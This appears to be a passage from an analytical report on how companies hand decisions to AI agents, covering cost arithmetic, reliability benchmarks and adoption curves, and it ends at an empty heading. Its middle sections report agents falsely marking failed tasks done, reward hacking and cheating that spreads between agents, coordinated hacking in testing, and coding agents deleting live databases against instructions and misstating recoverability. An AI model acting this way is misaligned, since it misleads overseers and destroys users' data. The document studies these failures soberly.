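Lending has some of the highest published rates of automation. Upstart, an American company that arranges loans for banks and credit unions, reported throughout 2025 that more than 90 per cent of its loans were fully automated. For a personal loan, this means that nobody at Upstart was involved from the applicant's first request for a rate to the payment of the money. The system is a statistical model trained on repayment records, and is closer to a conventional credit score than to an agent.

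Upstart calculates its automation rate as a share of loans made, so the rate leaves out applicants who did not get one. If 1,000 people apply and 100 receive a loan, 90 of them without a person's involvement, the company can report 90 per cent automation regardless of how the other 900 applications ended.

When a shopper pays by card, two companies can share the decision to approve the purchase. Mastercard said in early 2024 that its fraud system scored 143 billion transactions a year. The score goes to the bank that issued the card, whose own software approves or declines the purchase. People handle disputed and suspicious cases afterwards.

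The American insurer Lemonade says its software settles more than half of its claims without a person. After public criticism in 2021, the company said it does not let AI reject claims automatically. By its account, then, the software can pay a simple claim alone but has to send a doubtful one to an employee. This leads to some overpayments but protects customers from wrongful refusals that no person has reviewed. The software probably handles a smaller share of the money paid out than of the claims.

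### Inside 58 companies that use Claude

Individual cases are usually success stories that companies have chosen to publish. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is broader and includes failures. It draws on 66 interviews covering about 300 uses of AI at 58 American companies, ranging from new software companies to law firms, hauliers and century-old manufacturers.

All 58 companies are Anthropic customers. A company that rejected Claude, or tried it and gave up, could not appear in the study, and interviewees may have been polite about the product because its supplier was asking. The interviews were also anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the accounts. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety and did not try to make them representative. The study is therefore useful for understanding how companies hand work over, but much less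 useful for estimating how many do.

*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes three patterns. In one, top-down automation, managers choose a process and introduce AI to take over some of the work. It reports that one company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent.

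*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that managers had hoped each reviewer would get through twice as many documents. Some reviewers began to finish in two minutes, but others still took more than ten, and managers considered handing out gift cards to speed them up. The reviewers evidently still had to complete each case, so the agent did the checking but had no authority to approve. The company had changed its hiring plan before most of the expected savings arrived.

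Top-down projects also need the help of the people whose work they automate. Experts have to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the results. One compared this to building their own coffin. Other employees worried about surveillance. One supervisor began each day with an AI-generated report on employees' workloads and error rates, and could question employees about a single slow hour.

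The second pattern is bottom-up experimentation, in which employees automate parts of their own jobs. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles, and quality inspectors who didn't know how to code built a program to monitor filtration rates at a chemical plant. Faisal reports that the researchers could categorise roughly 100 pieces of AI-built software, of which 80 per cent automated a manual task and 20 per cent replaced existing software.

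These experiments can shift work onto colleagues. One enthusiast sent the IT team seven pages of instructions that Claude had written, which took far longer to understand than to produce. Some employees hid what they had automated because they expected more work if they admitted how much time it saved.

In the third pattern, companies reorganise jobs around AI. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and compile a progress report for the client. An agent now does both, and the manager spends that time discussing problems with the client. Other companies merged product management, design, programming and testing into one job, so one person could take a product from start to finish.

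Interviewees gave their highest ratings to uses that involved more reorganisation. Reorganising may make AI more valuable, but companies may also reorganise only around tools that already work well. Some interviewees will have championed the changes themselves, which may have raised their ratings.

Among the uses whose benefits interviewees described, 55 per cent increased the company's output and 19 per cent cut costs. Another 7 per cent mainly benefited employees, nearly always by removing tedious work, and 1 per cent gave them more rest. Of the uses that increased output, about half sped up or extended existing work, and the other half improved products or created new ones. Each use counts equally in these percentages, whether one inspector opens the tool once a week or it runs thousands of times a day.

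Most of the examples involve producing something, such as a report, a program or a legal draft. Companies can hand over such a task completely and still make the decision themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", such as writing reports and coding software.

### What delegated decisions have in common

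Set side by side, the named cases differ most in what happens to the difficult ones.

| Company | What AI settles alone | Share of cases | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Low-risk changes to Claude Code | Unclear | Riskier changes and protected parts of the code |
| L'Oréal | Nothing, in the discount example | None | The choice to give a discount |
| Klarna | Routine customer questions | About two-thirds of chats in the first month | Complicated questions and VIP service |
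| Uber | Nothing; it fills in the invoice fields | None | Checking the fields |
| Walmart | Terms with small suppliers, within set limits | 64% of suppliers in the pilot | The limits, and larger suppliers |
| Upstart | Loans that its model approves | Over 90% of loans made | Loans that need extra checks |
| Lemonade | Payment of simple claims | Over half of claims | Doubtful and complicated claims |

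Most of the decisions that AI settles alone are frequent, cheap to check, reversible and limited in value. A small calculation explains why. Suppose that a person's approval costs *s* per case and catches an error in a share *e* of cases. If nobody catches it, the error costs the company *L*, of which it can later recover a share *r*. Dropping the approval then saves money if

*s* > *e* × *L* × (1 − *r*)

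An accounts department might spend €2 on each approval, with the clerk catching an error in one invoice in 500. If a typical error is a €600 overpayment that the company never recovers, errors would cost €1.20 per invoice without the approval, so dropping it would save 80 cents. If a typical error is a duplicate payment of €12,600, errors would cost €25.20 per invoice before any recovery, and the approval is worth keeping unless the company can recover more than 92 per cent of the money.

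How often a decision comes up matters because a company has to build and test an agent before it saves any money. If the agent saves 80 cents an invoice, it must process 100,000 invoices to recover an initial outlay of €80,000. Business use of AI is fairly concentrated in a few tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic found that the ten most common tasks made up 32 per cent of the traffic from business customers' own software, compared with 24 per cent on its chat service.

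A company can recover only the losses it discovers, so its other safeguards depend on the AI's work being easy to check. Some tasks take a long time to check. The News International's *Anthropic's AI expert spends half her time saying no* (2026) explains that a skilled person may need longer to review and correct the AI's work than to do the task alone. Kristen Swanson, who leads research on AI fluency at Anthropic, calls this a "discernment tax". Automated tests spare programmers much of this work, but no comparable test exists for whether a customer deserved a refund.

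Loans fit the pattern less well, because a personal loan can run to tens of thousands of dollars and the lender can't simply cancel it once the borrower has spent the money. But a lender can charge enough interest to cover the average loss across thousands of loans, so one bad decision does little damage to the business. The limit on value therefore applies more to the whole portfolio than to each loan.

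### When somebody else bears the loss

The calculation includes only the company's own losses, which helps explain why companies have automated some decisions with very high stakes for other people. Health insurers are the clearest example. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a test, the patient gets the bill and the insurer keeps the money. *L* is then close to zero, or even negative, however serious the mistake is for the patient.

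*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, describes such a system at the American insurer Cigna. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

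At that rate, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna had a doctor sign every refusal, but in practice the software made the decision. The software was a simple matching program, not an AI agent, but the case shows that a count of "human-approved" decisions can include ones that software made in practice.

Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost tests and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. ProPublica's numbers came from internal company documents, which makes them better evidence than a press release, but they cover only one insurer and one program.

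Like the ordinary cases, these refusals are frequent, most are for modest sums, and a patient can appeal. But an internal document estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would do so. A reversible decision may hardly ever be reversed if the person who has to challenge it is ill or doesn't know that a mistake has happened. Under Lemonade's rule, software can pay claims but not refuse them, so the company, rather than the customer, bears the loss when the software decides too hastily.

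Hiring screens have the same problem, but it is harder to detect. When software rejects an applicant, the employer never finds out how well that person would have done the job, so its records don't show which rejections were wrong. It notices a mistake only when it hires somebody unsuitable. An employer with hundreds of applications for a post may still save money by screening them automatically, even if the software rejects many good candidates. Automatic screening has already led to lawsuits.

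AI can also take part in hiring without deciding who gets the job. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions and about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 18 per cent more likely to start work, and their retention after a month was 17 per cent higher.

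This evidence is much stronger than the company figures for the other functions, because applicants were randomly assigned to speak to the AI. It shows that an AI can gather better information for a recruiter in a large, standardised hiring process. The experiment did not test whether software would reject the right people.

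## Are agents reliable enough to be left alone?

Agents are not yet reliable enough to be left alone with office work that calls for judgement. The best models fall short of a professional standard on most tests drawn from real jobs, and they often report a failed task as complete. They do much better on narrow tasks with a clear right answer, a few of which already need little checking.

### Average and dependable success

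Most tests measure the share of tasks an agent completes when it tries each one once. A company that wants to stop checking an agent's work also needs to know whether the agent would get the same case right every time.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure for this called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks in the test. If the agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

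pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. Suppose an agent handles the same refund request ten times and gets it right eight times. Its average success is 80 per cent. There are 210 ways to pick four attempts out of ten, and 70 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 70/210, or 33 per cent.

Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In the refund example, pass@4 is 100 per cent because only two attempts failed. Pass@k suits code because a programmer can run tests and keep the attempt that works, whereas a company cannot process a customer's refund several times and keep the best result.

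Pass^k can also distinguish between two agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 kinds of request out of 100 and always fails on the other 20, while a second agent gets every kind right in eight attempts out of ten. Both average 80 per cent, but pass^4 is 80 per cent for the first agent and 33 per cent for the second. The company can send the 20 difficult kinds to a person and leave the first agent alone with the rest, but it would have to check everything the second agent does.

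In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline, with access to records and a written policy. It passes a task if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its replies contain the necessary information. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, called pass^8, was only about 25 per cent. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent (0.61⁸), so it was much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Those scores are out of date, but the method is still in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for measuring consistency because errors can build up over a long conversation.

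Even a perfect score on a test of this size would not prove much. An agent that completed all 115 tasks in the shop section once could still have a true failure rate of up to about 2.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that failures are rarer than one in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 representative cases without a failure. Few companies are likely to test that much before launch, which may help explain why so many of VentureBeat's respondents had seen a tested feature fail in front of customers.

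### Tests drawn from real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the requirements it sets for its employees. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of them on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

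*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, among them newer versions of both leaders. None, including the two that top Epoch's index of general capability, met the employee standard.

October's score of 65 per cent is not the share of work that a company could leave to the agent alone, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if an employee had submitted it. Some mistakes were serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

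Epoch's scores may also understate progress, because the group removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work.

The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests agents on projects that clients paid freelancers to do, from floor plans to animated advertisements. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the index came out in 2025. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's tests, achieved the higher score. Much of the work involves 3D models,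 video or sound, so the result is a poor guide to how an agent would handle invoices.

Scale AI reports that reviewers agreed in 94.4 per cent of cases, but two reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they disagree about the few good projects.

AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier, is closer to back-office work. Agents must complete workflows across several business applications, and they pass only if every condition Zapier checks is met at the end. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent in September 2026, up from 28.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to EChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. Zapier's overall scores usually vary by less than 1 per cent between runs, but an agent can fail different tasks each time and still get a similar score.

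Agents score very low on tests that set hard tasks and require a perfect result. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3 per cent of 91 tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a much higher score for the company's own model, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating computer software.

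| Test | Work | What counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Epoch's own research and design tasks | Share of the employee requirements met | 65% on average, with no task fully up to standard |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | A client would accept the work as at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% of projects |
| AutomationBench | Workflows across business applications | Every checked condition is true | 41.4% of tasks |
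| The Decoder's 91 tasks | Knowledge work | The task is fully solved | 3% of tasks |

Agents look better on METR's measure of task length. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for one Claude model is out of date. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's study of agents at four AI developers, puts the figure for early 2026 at more than two days, about the longest that METR's tasks could measure. But METR's headline figure refers to tasks that agents complete half the time. URIBurner also reports that agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of the successful runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more.

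Task length is also a poor way to choose which office jobs to hand over to agents. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took professionals longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's measure works better for software, where longer tasks tend to be harder for AI.

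### Failures that look like successes

When an agent recognises that it has failed and escalates the case, the company loses time but can still get the right result. However, agents often do not recognise their failures. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an analysis of earlier models in which agents reported the task as done in 72 per cent of Claude Opus's failures, 84 per cent of GPT-5.4's and 91 per cent of Gemini's.

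If GPT-6 Astra reported 80 per cent of its failed tasks as done, 1,000 AutomationBench tasks would produce 414 correct results, 469 failures reported as done and 117 reported as failures. Fewer than half of its "done" messages would be true. Astra may report its failures more accurately than the older models, but its rate of false reports would have to be far below 80 per cent before a company could rely on those messages.

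Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In the test that The Decoder describes, weaker models missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. For example, an accounts clerk would notice an empty payment file at once, but could easily overlook a discount that the agent had missed on page 14 of a contract.

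AI reviewers miss many of these failures too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to agree with human reviewers on older models. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25 per cent, so at least 65 per cent of the work it accepted was not good enough. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the crude, untextured model was visible only in the 3D file. The judge still ranked models in nearly the right order, so a company could use one like it to compare two agents, but not to decide whether either can work alone.

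### How often agents cheat

Some failures come from cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent exploits a flaw in the checks on its work to get a passing result. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating by AI agents. It has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

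| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the comparison between models more trustworthy. The rates don't predict how often agents would cheat in a company's own work, because the test scenarios have to offer an opportunity to cheat and many real invoices do not.

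The ranking matters even to a company that uses agents only for minor tasks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that a model that cheats on minor tasks will also cheat when the stakes are higher. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

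Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a dependable check. Every model that Britain's AI Security Institute tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked, CyberScoop reports. The institute searched records of its own evaluations for actions that broke the rules. It treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some.

The more agents share a process, the more likely it is that at least one of them will cheat. If four agents handle a case and each independently cheats at Fable 5.2's rate, at least one will cheat in 15 per cent of cases (1 − 0.959⁴). At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, the figure is 3 per cent. Companies often give simple steps to a cheaper model, and one agent that cheats often can cancel out the benefit of using others that rarely do. With three agents at Astra's rate and one at Gemini 3.8 Flash's, 64 per cent of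 cases would involve some cheating.

### Cheating that spreads

The calculation assumes that agents do not influence one another, but they do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write code for a problem with one faulty test, which correct code failed. An honest agent could submit its code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

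When agents running on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

An agent could also start cheating without an example. When one sentence in the instructions said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A company could easily write a similar sentence. If an invoice agent's instructions mention that the system pays any invoice which passes the matching check, the agent might change the quantity received from 400 to 420 to make the invoice pass. This example is a guess, because Vaid tested only programming.

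Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a rejected one in the record. The rejected code showed them how to pass a test that legitimate code could not. Companies that keep a shared log of agents' work should therefore consider hiding rejected attempts from other agents while keeping them for auditors.

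Warnings from honest agents worked better. Without a warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. One warning about the faulty test cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. An agent that finds a faulty check needs a way to report it before another agent's workaround is accepted.

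Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a second problem. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Starting a new agent for each invoice should therefore limit how far cheating spreads from one case to the next, although the new agent would lack any useful context the old one had gathered.

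In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheats in these networks were not labelled as accepted, which may have weakened the effect of a neighbour's example.

The results also depend heavily on the model. Most of the headline rates come from GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so not every Claude model is safe. Companies should test the whole team of agents they plan to use, because how a model behaves alone may not predict how it behaves in a group.

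Agents have also broken rules together outside planned experiments on cheating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days. This happened during testing rather than business use.

### Accidents in business use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent had permission to change the live database. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes, but nothing in the software enforced this. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies and wrongly reported that they could not be restored, but he was able to restore them. Replit's chief executive apologised,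 and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

Amazon had a similar accident a few months later, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at the company's cloud division had let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service that shows customers their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon blamed human error rather than AI, saying that an engineer's access was broader than it should have been. It began requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

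Amazon's explanation is partly right, because a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But it is riskier to give broad access to an agent that may delete a system as a convenient way to fix it. Replit limited what the agent could reach, and Amazon put a second person between the agent and the live system, so neither remedy relied on improving the model.

People have also reported many less serious incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, mainly by users. A language model classified 17 per cent of the reports as involving destructive actions, 3.4 per cent as severe, and 79 per cent as involving no real damage or a recoverable loss. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deletes something than about one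 that works. The collection also can't show how often agents misbehave, because it does not count the tasks that went well.

The accompanying essay, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, argues that losses have been small because companies have given agents only small jobs. That is plausible, and it makes a good record so far weak evidence of what would happen if an agent had more authority.

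METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some reason for optimism. In 25 of its incidents, an agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived somebody, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Many of these cases come from METR's own tests rather than from ordinary business.

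### Comparing agents with people

Supporters of wider delegation argue that companies shouldn't insist on a perfect agent if that means keeping a worse process. Clerks misread invoices, get tired and approve things without looking, and companies accept some of these mistakes. If clerks make an error on 1 per cent of 100,000 invoices a year and an agent on 0.5 per cent, the agent would make 500 fewer errors a year.

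That argument uses the right standard, provided that the company counts the cost of errors as well as their number. If a clerk makes errors on 1% of invoices at an average cost of €300 each, and an agent makes errors on 0.5% at €900 each, the average loss per invoice is €3.00 for the clerk and €4.50 for the agent.

Sceptics reply that an agent's errors differ in kind from a person's because they are correlated. Every copy of the agent uses the same model and instructions, so if it misreads a supplier's contract, it makes the mistake on all of that supplier's invoices, not just those that reach one clerk's desk. An agent also works much faster than a clerk, who at 30 invoices a day would need more than three weeks to get 500 wrong.

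Correlation between errors can make the worst years much worse without changing the average. Suppose the agent averages 500 errors a year, but they come in batches of 500, each caused by one misunderstanding, and the batches arrive at random about once a year. The agent would make no errors in 37 per cent of years, but in 8 per cent it would have three or more batches, which is at least 1,500 errors, compared with the clerks' usual 1,000. If its errors were independent, it would almost never have a year that bad.

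Errors that come in batches are easier to find and correct. An auditor's sample is almost certain to include an error from a batch of 500, and the company can then correct the instructions once for every copy of the agent. The company may still find out too late if the agent makes all 500 payments in an afternoon and the audit is at the end of the month. People can make errors in batches too, for example when a training manual is wrong.

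Few studies can settle whether agents are reliable enough to handle a particular business process alone, because they rarely count errors by people and agents on the same cases. Epoch and the Remote Labor Index compare AI with finished professional work, not with the mistakes people routinely make. Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment used human and AI interviewers in the same process, but it measured job offers and retention, not wrong decisions.

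A company could make the comparison itself by giving the same past invoices to its clerks and to the agent, and having someone else establish the right answers. The clerks and the agent would each have to process roughly 4,700 invoices for the company to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent. The company should also record which invoices each got wrong, since an agent that fails on one supplier's contracts needs a different remedy from one that fails at random.

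The case for leaving an agent alone is strongest when a company has found that the agent's errors cost less in total than its clerks' errors, and when the software limits how much a single misunderstanding can cost. A clerk's slowness limits these losses, but for an agent the company has to add a limit, such as a daily cap on payments to each supplier.

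## What sets the pace of adoption?

A company can buy access to an agent in an afternoon, but it needs much longer to connect the agent to its records, decide what the agent may do and learn to check its work. These slower steps seem to hold adoption back more than the limits of the models do. The share of companies with agents could therefore keep rising quickly while the share of decisions they hand over to agents rises slowly.

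### The S-shaped curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users become few. On a graph, the share of adopters traces an S. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed an equation that produces this shape:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and d*F*/d*t* is how fast that share is growing. The last term, 1 − *F*, is the share who have yet to adopt, and *p* + *qF* is the rate at which they adopt. The coefficient *p* covers influences that work even if nobody else has adopted, such as advertising or a vendor's sales visit. The coefficient *q* covers imitation. The equation multiplies it by *F* because a company with many adopters around it can see their results, hire their staff and worry about falling behind.

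Marketing researchers who pooled past estimates, mostly for consumer goods, found averages of about 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. With those values, the share of eventual adopters who have the product rises at first by 3 percentage points a year. It rises by 6 points a year once a tenth of them have it, by 11 points at the halfway mark, and by less than 4 points when only a tenth are left.

Because *F* is a share of *eventual* adopters, a forecaster also has to guess what share of all companies will ever adopt. Some companies will never have enough invoices to justify an agent.

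### Two points and many curves

McKinsey's surveys provide only two readings for large companies, with 27 per cent scaling agents in 2025 and 40 per cent in 2026. If *p* is zero, Bass's equation gives a logistic curve whose three unknowns are the ceiling, the speed and the starting date. Two readings can't determine all three, so the forecaster has to assume a value for one, usually the ceiling.

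If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor every year. That ratio was 27/73, or 0.37, in 2025 and 40/60, or 0.67, in 2026, so the factor is 1.80. Adoption of 80 per cent means a ratio of 4, six times the 2026 figure. Reaching it would take ln 6 / ln 1.80, or about three years. If only 60 per cent of large companies will ever scale agents, the curve through the same two points levels off before reaching 80 per cent.

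| Assumed ceiling | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 40% | 55% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 27% | 40% | 53% | 64% | 71% |
| 60% | 27% | 40% | 50% | 55% | 58% |

Next year's survey probably won't show which curve is right either, because the highest and lowest differ by only 5 points in 2027 and the survey's sampling error is about plus or minus 4 points. The gap grows to 13 points by 2028, so a survey that year would be more likely to tell them apart.

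Sampling error also makes the speed uncertain. The curve with a 100 per cent ceiling would take six years from 2026 to reach 80 per cent if the true shares were 30 and 37 per cent, but less than two years if they were 24 and 43 per cent. For smaller companies, which went from 21 to 22 per cent, the same calculation gives about 45 years. This spread suggests that none of these dates is reliable.

All of these curves count companies. The share of decisions that agents make could follow a much later curve of its own.

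### The case for slow spread

People who expect slow adoption often cite the electric motor. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came in the following decade.

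A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Early attempts like these brought little advantage, according to an article on AI from the technology publisher O'Reilly. The gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But few owners would tear down a working factory to make these changes, so many waited until the old one wore out.

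Steam power, too, was slow to raise productivity. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found no noticeable gain until after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's first engines. The industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise productivity overall.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes a further delay. To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, companies have to retrain staff and redesign processes. This work is an investment, but company accounts and national statistics mostly treat it as a cost that produces nothing. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and later rises faster than actual productivity, which gives the J shape. When the economists corrected the American figures for this kind of investment related to computers and software, productivity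 at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official level.

Suppose that 20 clerks process 120,000 invoices a year, or 6,000 each. For a year, four of them write instructions for an agent and test it, while the other 16 process 96,000 invoices. Output per clerk drops by 20 per cent to 4,800, although nobody has become less productive. The following year, the agent helps all 20 process 150,000 invoices, or 7,500 each. Output per clerk is then 25 per cent higher than at the start, but a comparison with the previous year alone would overstate the gain at 56 per cent.

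The J-curve argument about AI is hard to test early, because a technology that will pay off in five years can look the same in its first two years as one that never will. Only companies that adopted AI early can provide evidence that it pays off, if their profits start to rise before those of other companies.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the historical pattern to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades, and they don't assume that models will stop improving. They separate four steps: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and companies start using them, and organisations and laws change to suit them. In slides on the argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each step its own speed limits.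 Products have to become reliable as well as capable, users have to learn, and companies have to reorganise.

The slides also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, makes a similar point with data from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. These figures are from before agents became common in offices.

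Their position has changed little as the models have improved, though they now state a clearer exception. In the abstract for a May seminar at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Narayanan took seriously the possibility that AI will automate most cognitive work, but still expected its effects to unfold over decades. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in capabilities will. AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research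 papers that leading agents produced.

Narayanan and Kapoor have called their thesis almost tautological, since hardly anyone denies that companies have to adapt before they benefit from AI. The claim that adapting will take decades is much stronger, and the history of electricity supports it only if the steps that slowed the adoption of electricity also slow the adoption of AI.

### The case for fast spread

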